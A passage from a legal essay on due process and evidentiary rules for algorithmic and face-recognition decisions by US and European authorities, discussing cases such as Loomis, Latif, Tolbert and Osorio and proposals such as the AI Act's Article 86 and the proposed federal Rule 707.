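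Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, think machine learning can satisfy *Mathews* fairly easily, because an agency can measure the system's error rate and show that it is lower than its officials'. That is a good answer on the risk of error, but it doesn't give the person flagged notice of the case against her. If her file contains somebody else's conviction, she needs to see the file however accurate the system is on average.

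Citron's proposed record of each decision would contain less for a neural network than for the rule-based programs she had in mind, because a network doesn't store reasons. It would still contain the inputs, the network's version and the score. The inputs alone would let people find incorrect records, which are the easiest errors in the table to correct.

### Scores that people have challenged in court

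American courts have been most willing to intervene when a score largely decided the outcome and nobody outside the vendor could check it. None of the leading cases involved a neural network, but they raise the same problem.

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. Her Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court ruled for her on due process grounds because the vendor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or a reason specific to her, so the decision lacked "ascertainable standards".

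Houston's school district used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and dismissed some teachers based on the ratings. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to throw out the teachers' due process claim, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district couldn't correct one teacher's score promptly, since a correction would have changed other teachers' scores. The judge didn't order the company to reveal its formula, reasoning that if a secret formula is incompatible with due process, the remedy is for the public body to stop using it for such decisions. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

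Eric Loomis lost a similar argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment whose maker kept the weights secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records used to calculate the score and that the judge had said he would have given the same sentence without the score. But the court barred judges from letting the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required each report to carry a written warning that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have found bias against minorities.

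The warning is a weak safeguard, because a judge who reads it learns to distrust the score but not by how much. Loomis could confirm that his age was right but not that the formula weighted it sensibly. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that courts too often deny defendants access to the source code of software that helped convict them. The two cases differ mostly in how much the score counted. That gives agencies a reason to call every score "one factor among several", as Homeland Security does with its tools.

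Michigan accused many people of unemployment fraud without adequate notice. From 2013 to 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in claims. The system often spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, which could make it look as though she had been paid in weeks when she was out of work. It then sent her a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account she no longer used, and treated silence as fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. People had a right to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund, after the deadline had passed. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court let them seek damages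 for due process violations, and the state settled for $20 million.

An agency can also change what a risk assessment tool recommends without changing how it scores people. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses such a tool to score how likely an arrested person is to flee or endanger the public. For years the tool could recommend release, but in 2017 ICE altered it so that it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. In the New York office, about 47% of people rated low risk were released before the change, compared with 3% afterwards.

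In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge found that the office had in practice adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. He ordered it to stop, because both the immigration statute and due process require an individual decision. No detainee could have detected the policy from his own file, because the recommendation would have looked like a judgement about him. The evidence was in the release rates for all detainees, which the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained from public records. A right to reasons should therefore include disclosure of the system's overall results and any recent changes to it.

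### The no-fly list

The Houston judge could protect a trade secret and still help the teachers, because a school district can manage without a formula. Security agencies have a stronger reason for secrecy. Telling a man why the government suspects him may reveal an informant or an intercepted phone, and even telling him that he is a suspect may lead him to change his plans.

The no-fly list bars people from aircraft flying to, from or over the United States. Officials nominate people for the list, and as far as the public record shows, no neural network decides who goes on it, but the secrecy around the list would also cover one that did. Until 2015, when a traveller turned away by an airline complained to Homeland Security, the department would reply without confirming or denying that she was on the list.

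In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon applied *Mathews* to 13 US citizens who had been unable to fly, and held the procedure unconstitutional. They could not travel abroad, sometimes for years. The risk of error was high, because officials needed only a reasonable suspicion and heard only their own side. The judge accepted that preventing terrorism was a compelling interest, but she thought the government could offer unclassified summaries or show the evidence to lawyers with security clearance.

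The US government now tells citizens and permanent residents whether they are on the No Fly List. If they ask, it also gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons when it thinks it can. Sometimes it gives only some of the reasons, or none. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court accepted the new procedure for the plaintiffs who were still on the list.

Another appeal case, *Elhady v. Kable*, concerned the much larger terrorism watch list, which mostly leads to searches and questioning. A trial judge ruled in 2019 that listed citizens had too little chance to clear their names. The Fourth Circuit reversed him in 2021 because delays and inconvenience at airports and borders didn't deprive them of any "liberty" that the Constitution protects. Courts apply the *Mathews* balance only after finding such a loss. An innocent man whom a network flags for a two-hour search on every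 trip might therefore have no due process right to an explanation, at least in that circuit. This seems too strict, since the tenth search burdens him much more than the first, and the printed list of records would still cost $2.

Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, learned while abroad that he was on the no-fly list. He says FBI agents offered to remove him if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. The government took him off the list in 2016 without explanation and argued that this made his lawsuit moot. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but the Court held that this didn't show it wouldn't relist him later for the same reasons. The Court didn't decide whether listing him had been lawful.

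The case of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian academic who had studied at Stanford, is the best argument against leaving notice, reasons and hearings to the agencies. An FBI agent put her on the no-fly list in 2004 by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. The government had no case against her, and so no source to protect from her, but it invoked secrecy for years, and the mistake came out only when her lawsuit went to trial in late 2013.

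### Reasons that don't expose a source

Britain's highest court set a useful minimum for disclosure in the 2009 *AF* case, which concerned control orders. These orders restricted where terrorism suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government could show secret evidence to a "special advocate", a security-cleared lawyer who argued for the suspect but couldn't discuss that evidence with him. The judges held that the suspect must still know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. If the government wouldn't disclose that much, it couldn't rely on the evidence.

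A summary for the woman at the airport could meet this standard in a few sentences. It might state that she has entered the country five times this year on tickets bought at short notice, that a record places her in a conflict zone last March, and that a telephone number in her booking also appears in a current investigation. It could add that her score would have been below the threshold without the March record.

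She could answer each point. Her employer can confirm that she was at work in March, and the telephone number is the switchboard of her father's hospital. The summary omits who supplied the March record and whom the agency is investigating. The agency can check the summary's last sentence by deleting the record and running the network again.

Security officials object that smugglers can use such summaries to learn what to avoid. This is a real risk, especially if a gang collects summaries from many travellers. But a gang can already learn a good deal by sending people through and seeing who gets stopped, and a system that smugglers can defeat by buying a return ticket offers little protection. The agency can also withhold the exact threshold and weights, which an innocent traveller rarely needs.

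Sometimes even the allegation identifies the source, for instance when only two people attended the meeting it describes. The agency could then tell the person flagged only the month and the kind of conduct, and let a cleared lawyer and a judge examine the rest. If that still doesn't tell her enough to respond, the agency should be allowed to use the information only for something minor, such as searching her luggage, and not to end her residence.

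### The European right to an explanation

European law gives people a more direct claim to reasons. Under the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision may ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", though for years it was unclear exactly what this required.

The EU's top court ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The credit agency said its method was a trade secret. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the agency might give her a counterfactual explanation,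 which would tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

Trade secrets don't automatically defeat the right, and a national law can't exclude disclosure as a general rule. The company must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. This is better than *Loomis*, where no independent person saw the weights. The same arrangement could work for much security information, with a judge checking whether the secret is genuine and whether a summary would be enough.

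The ruling doesn't apply to the police, however. The data-protection directive that covers them lets a person ask what data they hold about her, but it gives her no equivalent right to learn the logic behind an automated decision, and it lets states restrict access to protect investigations. If access is restricted, she can ask the data-protection authority to check on her behalf, but the authority may tell her only that it has carried out the checks.

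Article 86 of the AI Act would fill part of this gap. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the person affected may ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers many police and border systems, and an agency can't avoid it by having an officer make the final decision.

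EU or national law may restrict the right under Article 86, and security agencies will presumably ask for restrictions. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same thing. Because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, a traveller probably can't rely on the right before December 2027. The phrase "main elements" is also vague. An officer could write that the system indicated a raised risk and that he agreed with it. That would describe the system's role accurately, but the traveller would have nothing specific to respond to.

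### Mobile Fortify

US immigration agents now run face searches in the street, where a person may have a few minutes to object. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, explains that when an ICE officer points a phone at someone, the Mobile Fortify app shows the person's biographical details and whether they have received a removal order. The app has made mistakes (it misidentified one woman twice), and agents have used it on American citizens. According to a Homeland Security document made public in 2025, people can't decline a scan.

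Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in late 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By Thompson's account, an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. This is a politician's account of a briefing, not a published rule, and it doesn't show how most agents behave. But a 2023 departmental directive had prohibited enforcement based solely on a face match. EPIC alleges that the department rescinded the directive in February 2025 and removed it from its website.

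If agents do give a match this weight, they will find it hard to justify under *Mathews*. A citizen stands to lose her liberty. The risk of error is serious, because the photographs come from the street and the database is enormous. An officer can reduce it in a few minutes by checking a passport number or telephoning the office that issued the birth certificate. The government has a fair point that documents can be forged or borrowed, and a birth certificate carries no photograph. That is a reason to check the document, but not to ignore it. Citizens also don't have to carry proof of citizenship, so an agent should allow time for somebody to fetch it. (Whether a match justifies an arrest at all is a separate question of probable cause.)

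The person has few ways to contest a match. She can show the agent her documents. If agents detain her, she can ask a federal court to order her release, and if they start deportation proceedings, she can dispute her identity before an immigration judge. FedScoop reported that, as of January 2026, ICE had set up no appeal process for the app itself. Someone whom agents scan and release may never learn what the app returned. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, Illinois says the department keeps the data for 15 years, including citizens' data. Court records from Maine, described in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026), show that ICE's data on a person can feed border screening, so a wrong match could matter again at an airport.

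ICE also wants to give a similar app to local police. Cox obtained an internal document on the plan, which could involve more than a thousand agencies and a database of hundreds of millions of images. Local officers have much less training in immigration status than ICE officers, and they would use the app on some people with wrong or outdated records during routine traffic stops.

Illinois and Chicago brought the broadest lawsuit in January 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy", roving patrols and warrantless arrests during an immigration operation in the city. According to Biometric Update, it accused agents of scanning children who were US citizens. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* lists the legal grounds as the Tenth Amendment,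 which reserves powers to the states, and limits on the authority Congress has given agencies.

On 30 November Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case without deciding whether the scans were lawful, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted in *Isabel's afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026). Many agents had left Illinois before the suit began, so the state could offer only "speculation as to possible future alleged misconduct" and had no standing to sue. Ellis said she didn't condone the administration's actions, and gave the state and city until 1 February to file a narrower complaint about policies that agents are still enforcing in Illinois.

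An individual who wants a court to stop future scans has a similar problem. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), he must show that officers will probably do the same thing to him again. That is close to impossible when the operation moves from city to city, even if officers will certainly scan somebody.

The three citizens who joined EPIC's suit in July 2026 may avoid this obstacle, because they complain about records that they say the department still holds. They had been watching immigration agents at work, and one says a Border Patrol agent told her he had "facial recognition". The plaintiffs allege that the department uses such records to cancel observers' fast-track status at airports. None of the suit's eight counts alleges a breach of due process, which may be prudent, since after *Elhady* a court could well hold that nobody has a protected interest in keeping fast-track status.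 The plaintiffs rely mainly on the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless the records are pertinent to authorised law enforcement.

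## Machine findings as grounds for arrest and as evidence in court

Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, even if that person can contest the arrest later. The Supreme Court has never defined probable cause as a numerical probability. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it let police arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine when none of them would say whose it was, so a chance of about one in three can evidently be enough. When a program picks someone out of millions of faces, the chance that he is the culprit is often much lower, and unlike the men in the car, he may never have been near the crime.

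A face match passes from an analyst to a detective, then to the judge who signs the warrant, and in principle to a jury. Each usually knows less about the search than the one before.

### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition to identify someone who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank. The search led him to Alain Vizcay Osorio, who went to jail. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

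On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that a person has committed a crime.

A warrant ordinarily protects the officer who obtained it, because a judge approved it. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no judge would have issued one if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had settled on Osorio. Omissions from a warrant application can therefore matter as much as the match itself.

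Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which spares officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that earlier cases had made clear. He argued that Osorio had not identified such a rule. The argument has some merit, since few courts had ruled on face matches at the time of the arrest. But the requirement of probable cause is very old, and new equipment shouldn't exempt an officer from it. Meredith rejected the defence for now. According to the complaint, Kilmer's own department treats face recognition only as a source of leads. Breaking department policy doesn't in itself violate the Constitution, but doing so makes it harder for a detective to say that he thought a match was enough for an arrest.

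The case is at an early stage. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the evidence may yet show that he checked more than Osorio alleges. He can appeal the immunity ruling immediately and claim immunity again before trial. The decision doesn't bind other judges. If they follow it, lawyers will argue mostly about what counts as corroboration.

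### *State v. Tolbert*

In an Ohio murder case, the detective did not tell the judge about a face search. On the evening of 14 February 2024, someone in Cleveland shot a man twice in the back as he walked home. Street cameras recorded the shooting, but not clearly enough to identify the killer. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera on the same street saw a man go to a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the killer's. They sent stills from the shop's camera to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for the face with Clearview AI's software.

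The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), a brief the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Ohio filed in his support. In his sworn application to search Tolbert's flat, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from the centre. He did not mention face recognition or the photographs of other people. A judge signed the warrant that day, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit.

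In January 2025 the trial judge excluded this evidence, comparing the search to an anonymous informant. The appeal court reversed the decision that September because the trial judge had not answered either of the two questions required by *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), not because it thought the warrant was sound. Calabrese (2025), writing for the court in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that a judge must first ask whether the officer made a false statement or a misleading omission, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, the judge sets the false material aside and asks whether the rest still amounts to probable cause.

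On 6 January 2026 the trial judge answered both questions in Tolbert's favour and excluded the evidence again. The state appealed three days later. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief that the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) filed that April, accuses the detective of having "scrubbed" the technology from his application.

Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that the state has argued the match was only one part of a wider investigation. This argument has some merit. The search put a name to the man in the shop, and detectives connected him to the killer by his clothes and walk, without anyone running the killer's face through the program. They had also watched him leave and re-enter the flat, so they could have asked to search it without knowing his name.

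The rest of the application also had gaps. The detective wrote that the killer had run "towards" the building. Tolbert's lawyers replied that no camera showed him going in, and that he had entered and left a different building on the street that night. A judge who read that an official centre had made an identification had little reason to ask about these gaps.

A notice on the centre's report told investigators to treat the result as a lead and verify it independently. The defence lawyers understandably cite this notice against the detective. But it also barred him from sharing the information outside his agency or using the result in "any court filing". A detective who obeyed all of it could not have told the judge about the search. Agencies that want judges to understand the limits of face recognition should remove those restrictions.

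### Tips, drug dogs and eyewitnesses

The trial judge's comparison with an anonymous tip comes from a familiar line of cases. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an unsigned letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and describing how they would fetch the next load from Florida. Officers watched the couple travel much as the letter predicted. The Supreme Court found probable cause, reasoning that someone who knew the travel plans probably also knew about the drugs.

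A face match includes no predictions of this kind. Once a detective has a name, he can confirm that the man exists, lives nearby and is on parole, but all of this would be true even if the man were innocent. On the other hand, anyone with access to a face-recognition program can test it on a million pairs of photographs, while the police can't test an anonymous tipster, who may be lying out of spite.

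A drug dog is a closer comparison for that reason. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a dog had alerted at the door handle of a truck. Florida's highest court wanted records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the police didn't need them. If a genuine organisation has tested and certified a dog in controlled conditions, a court may presume that its alert gives probable cause, though the defendant can challenge the training or the circumstances of the search. The justices distrusted field records because a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelt drugs left in the car the day before.

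A police force could argue by analogy that a match is enough because NIST, the US standards agency, has tested its algorithm. But NIST doesn't test a detective's blurred still from a particular shop. A more serious problem is that the reliability of a match depends on how the police choose what to search. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of cars that contain drugs and 5% of those that don't. If officers use it only on cars they already find suspicious, one in five of which contains drugs, 82% of its alerts are right. If they walk it past every car at a stadium, where one in 1,000 contains drugs, fewer than 2% of its alerts are right. A face search of a large database is much more like the stadium search.

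Police can usually arrest someone on the word of a credible eyewitness. A match from a search of millions of faces is often weaker grounds for arrest, even though the best algorithms compare faces more accurately than most people do. A witness often knows the culprit, or recognises him among a few people, one of whom the police suspect for some other reason. A program searching millions of faces will find the culprit if he is there and, if he isn't, will return the innocent people who look most like him. A match from the same program would be much better evidence if a fingerprint had already led the police to the suspect.

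This suggests that additional evidence corroborates a face match only if it would fit an innocent lookalike less well than the actual culprit. Phone records that place the suspect at the bank meet this test, since a lookalike would probably have been somewhere else, but another person's opinion that the two faces look alike does not, since it would fit a lookalike just as well.

### Showing a witness the machine's candidate

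Two lawsuits from 2026 concern this weaker kind of evidence. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A face search flagged Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old who lives about 300 miles away in Fort Myers. According to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, the police obtained a warrant using the match and the fact that an employee had picked his picture from a photo lineup. Dillon spent a night in jail. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that the police didn't tell the judge how poor the original image was or what a plate-reader search had shown.

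The other suit concerns thefts from banks in North Dakota. US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother who says she had never been to North Dakota, and she spent nearly six months in jail. On 15 September she sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million, alleging that investigators pursued her despite evidence that she was in Tennessee at the time (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). According to earlier press accounts of the court file, the detective had compared her pictures with the bank's footage himself and noted similar features, build and hair. One would expect the same similarities in an innocent person whom a program had selected because she resembled the thief.

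The face search made the employee's choice in Dillon's case much less informative, even though she may have seen the man himself. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from a six-photograph lineup 60% of the time. If the police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his looks, she might pick him 5% of the time. Her choice is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent, which makes it strong evidence. If an innocent man is in the lineup because a program found him to be one of the closest lookalikes among millions of people, she might pick him 40% of the time, and her choice is only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty.

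These percentages are invented, but they show how much difference this can make. Take a man who has a 5% chance of being the culprit before the lineup:

| How police found the suspect | Picked if guilty | Picked if innocent | Chance of guilt after the witness picks him |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reasons unrelated to his looks | 60% | 5% | 39% |
| By a face search | 60% | 40% | 7% |

Police could reduce the problem by taking the other five photographs from the same search results, so that the suspect isn't the only close lookalike. After studying the suspect's photograph, the witness may remember that face instead of the one she saw at the restaurant, and police can't easily undo this. If she then points to the same man in court, her confidence adds very little to the case against him.

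Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search produced her name and the victim picked her from a photo lineup. In a brief supporting her, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on a face-search result is "inherently suggestive". In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for the detective, finding that Woodruff hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal circuit, so its appeals court could eventually have to decide whether a lineup like Woodruff's is enough to distinguish a case from Osorio's.

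Someone wrongly arrested can suffer long after the police admit the mistake. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly identified. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived. The ACLU of Florida counted 15 people in the United States, including Dillon, whom police are known to have arrested after a false match.

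### Detroit's rules

Detroit agreed to the strictest American police rules on face searches in June 2024, when it settled a suit by Robert Williams. In 2020 its officers had arrested him at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had returned an old driving-licence photograph of him, and the police had then shown a lineup to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the shop's video. She picked Williams, but this only repeated the comparison the program had already made.

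Under the settlement:

- police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-search result, or because of a photo lineup that directly followed one
- they may not put someone in a lineup solely because of a face search, and first need independent and reliable evidence linking him to the crime
- officers must receive training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour
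- the department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The second rule is the most important because it stops police from using a weak match to get an eyewitness identification that seems strong. It would have excluded the lineups in Woodruff's and Dillon's cases unless the police had found other evidence first. But detectives will sometimes have the right man and no evidence except a match, and will have to let him go while they look for more.

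The settlement applies only to Detroit. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Most other American police forces can still write rules that treat a match as a lead and let each detective decide how much further to investigate.

### Reliability tests, and how a match avoids them

The rules are stricter at trial, at least on paper. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a federal judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for the jury to hear. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. Many states follow the same approach, and others use an older test based only on general acceptance. Since December 2023, the federal rule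 has stated explicitly that the side offering the evidence must show that it is more likely than not reliable.

A leading face-recognition algorithm would do well on a court's criterion of testing, but less well on standards, because analysts may edit a picture before searching and choose from the results by eye. The error rate is even harder to establish, because the rate on good photographs is a poor guide to the rate on a dark picture taken from above.

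Courts seldom consider whether a face match is reliable enough to admit as evidence. In Tolbert's case, prosecutors said they wouldn't present the match at trial, so the judge didn't hold a *Daubert* hearing. If the evidence from the flat had been admissible, the jury could have heard about the pistol without learning that a face search had helped the police find it.

Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes a digital version of an old police practice, in which the official account of an investigation leaves out the secret lead that prompted it. The defence can't challenge a search that it doesn't know about. The article adds that police may use language models to draft reports in ways that obscure these digital steps.

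*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause to hold a suspected drunk driver after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the report. A program can correct an officer's grammar without harm, but a report is useful to a judge because it records what the officer saw. If the program may have added a mention of slurred speech because such reports usually include one, the judge needs the officer or the video to confirm it.

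### Access to code and error rates

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court allowed defendants to examine a facial recognition match that prosecutors don't intend to present. After an armed robbery at a shop, New Jersey analysts found no match, but the New York police did, and two shop employees then picked Francisco Arteaga from photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose the program's name and maker, its error rates, the database, the original picture and any edits, the other candidates, and the analyst's qualifications. The search had led the police to Arteaga, so its weaknesses might help him show that they had arrested the wrong man.

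The list of candidates may be the most useful item. If the program ranked Arteaga below a man who lived near the shop, a jury would understand the problem without knowing anything about neural networks.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the same court considered whether the defence could examine a program's source code. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use TrueAllele, a commercial program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The company offered to let a defence expert look at the code under heavy restrictions, and said that reading its roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court ordered disclosure under a protective order to keep the company's secrets from its competitors. It noted that outside reviewers had found mistakes in similar programs that courts had already relied on.

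TrueAllele isn't a neural network, and its source code contains the scientific assumptions that the expert wants to check. Reading the code of a face-recognition program would be less informative, because most of what the network has learnt is in its weights. The defence would usually learn more by running the program on its own pictures. The defence could degrade photographs of known people until they were as poor as the one from the robbery, search for them, and count how often the program returned a stranger. Under *Arteaga*, a defendant gets the published error rates, but those may come from a very different set of photographs.

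### The dispute over Cybercheck

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold American police and prosecutors a tool called Cybercheck that nobody outside the company could test. Cybercheck was supposed to use machine learning to search public information online and work out whether a suspect's devices had been near a crime scene. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that it was more than 90% accurate.

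Defence lawyers couldn't find out how Mosher arrived at this percentage. Calculating it requires a set of cases in which the person's location is known independently, and Mosher didn't produce a convincing one. In an Akron murder case, lawyers said the company had supplied two reports with essentially the same findings but different dates, only one of which was the date of the shooting. Mosher had also claimed in court to have given expert evidence in Canadian cases, but prosecutors there denied it.

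NBC News reported in 2024 that a New York judge had barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors hadn't shown it was reliable or widely accepted. An Ohio judge had excluded it after Mosher refused to disclose the method. Other courts had let juries hear it in murder trials. The judges in New York and Ohio applied ordinary reliability rules, so the existing law was adequate, but it worked only where a defence lawyer had the time and technical help to ask how the tool had been tested.

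### Evidence from seized devices

Digital forensics often avoids this difficulty, because the network finds evidence that people can then examine for themselves. Suppose investigators seize a laptop containing 400,000 pictures, and a neural network flags 900 as possible images of child abuse. An examiner reviews the 900, spending some time on 840 that turn out not to be illegal, and finds 60 that are. The prosecution relies on those 60 pictures at trial, so it doesn't matter whether the network scored them 0.6 or 0.99.

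The network's misses are a bigger problem, and they can harm the defendant. A network trained to find incriminating messages won't necessarily flag a message in which the suspect arranges to be in another town on the evening of the crime. If the examiner reads only what the network flags, nobody on the prosecution side will see that message. The defence therefore needs a complete copy of the device and the search settings, as well as the flagged files.

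Reliability matters more when the output itself is the evidence. Solanke's network predicted where a suspect's deleted e-mails had been. That prediction could justify asking the e-mail provider for its copies, but alone it would be poor evidence that a particular message existed, because it gives a jury nothing to read. Enhanced video raises a similar problem. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington State refused to let a murder defendant show the jury a phone video that an AI tool had sharpened. Such tools fill in detail that the camera didn't record, based on what similar pictures usually contain. A sharpened image of an object in someone's hand may therefore show an object that was likely given the tool's training data, even if the person held something else.

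Flags can also determine whether police may open a file without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four e-mail attachments to known illegal images, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeal court held that an investigator needed a warrant to do so. Another appeal court had ruled the other way in *United States v. Miller* (2020), relying on the near certainty of such matches. Google's software compared digital fingerprints, which almost never coincide for different files. A neural network that flags a new picture because it resembles illegal ones offers no such certainty, so even the reasoning in *Miller* would hardly justify opening the file without a warrant.

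### Proposed Rule 707 and the English presumption

American reliability tests were written mainly for human experts, so a party might avoid them by presenting a machine's output through a witness who merely operated it. The advisory committee on federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, the judge would apply any reliability test it would face as expert testimony. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

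The judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027, even if every body in the process approved it without delay. The Justice Department's representative opposed it in committee. One objection is that judges can already exclude unreliable evidence. Another is that the rule might encourage parties to do without experts, leaving nobody for the other side to question.

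The proposal would close a gap, but it wouldn't have helped Osorio. Federal evidence rules largely don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant, so a detective can rely on a match that would be inadmissible at trial. To get the warrant, the detective only has to show probable cause and not mislead the judge.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to prove that the computer was working properly, but Parliament repealed that requirement with effect from 2000, partly because it had become a burden in routine cases. The older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments took its place.

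The Post Office scandal exposed the weakness of this approach. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many based on shortfalls recorded by an accounting system called Horizon. The defendants had to produce some evidence that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and the software's supplier held the records that would have shown it. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024.

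In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software. The call didn't change the law, but in it the Ministry suggested separating complex software from everyday material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. That would be sensible, because making prosecutors call an engineer to prove that a phone displayed a text message correctly would waste a lot of money.

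The presumption is even less suitable for neural networks than it was for Horizon. Horizon's bugs made it record transactions incorrectly, but a face-recognition network that matches a photo to the wrong person may be working as designed, with no bug for the defence to find. Even if a court presumes that the computer worked, it still needs to know how often the network is wrong under the conditions of the case.

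### Whether a machine may give an opinion

In *The Opinion of Machines*, Karnow (2017), a judge in San Francisco, argues that some programs produce opinions that no person reached first, and that courts should be able to admit these opinions without finding a human expert to adopt them. In his view, the rule against hearsay does not bar them, since it covers statements by people. A court can judge the machine by its record. If a network has correctly classified 990 of 1,000 relevant test cases, the jury learns more from that result than from an expert's attempt to explain the network's weights.

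This argument is strong when applied to face recognition and similar tasks. Explanations of a network's output often misrepresent how the network produced it, whereas test results show what the network does. Courts also accept human skills that nobody can fully explain, such as recognising a friend's voice on the telephone. Cybercheck would have failed under Karnow's approach because its supplier couldn't show a satisfactory record.

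Roth (2017), in *Machine Testimony*, is more worried about what a good record can conceal. A machine can give a false or misleading output because of how somebody designed it, what somebody typed in, or the conditions in which somebody used it. The jury can't watch it hesitate, and the defence can't cross-examine it. Roth therefore proposes safeguards suited to machines:

- rules for designing and testing a program before anyone uses it in court
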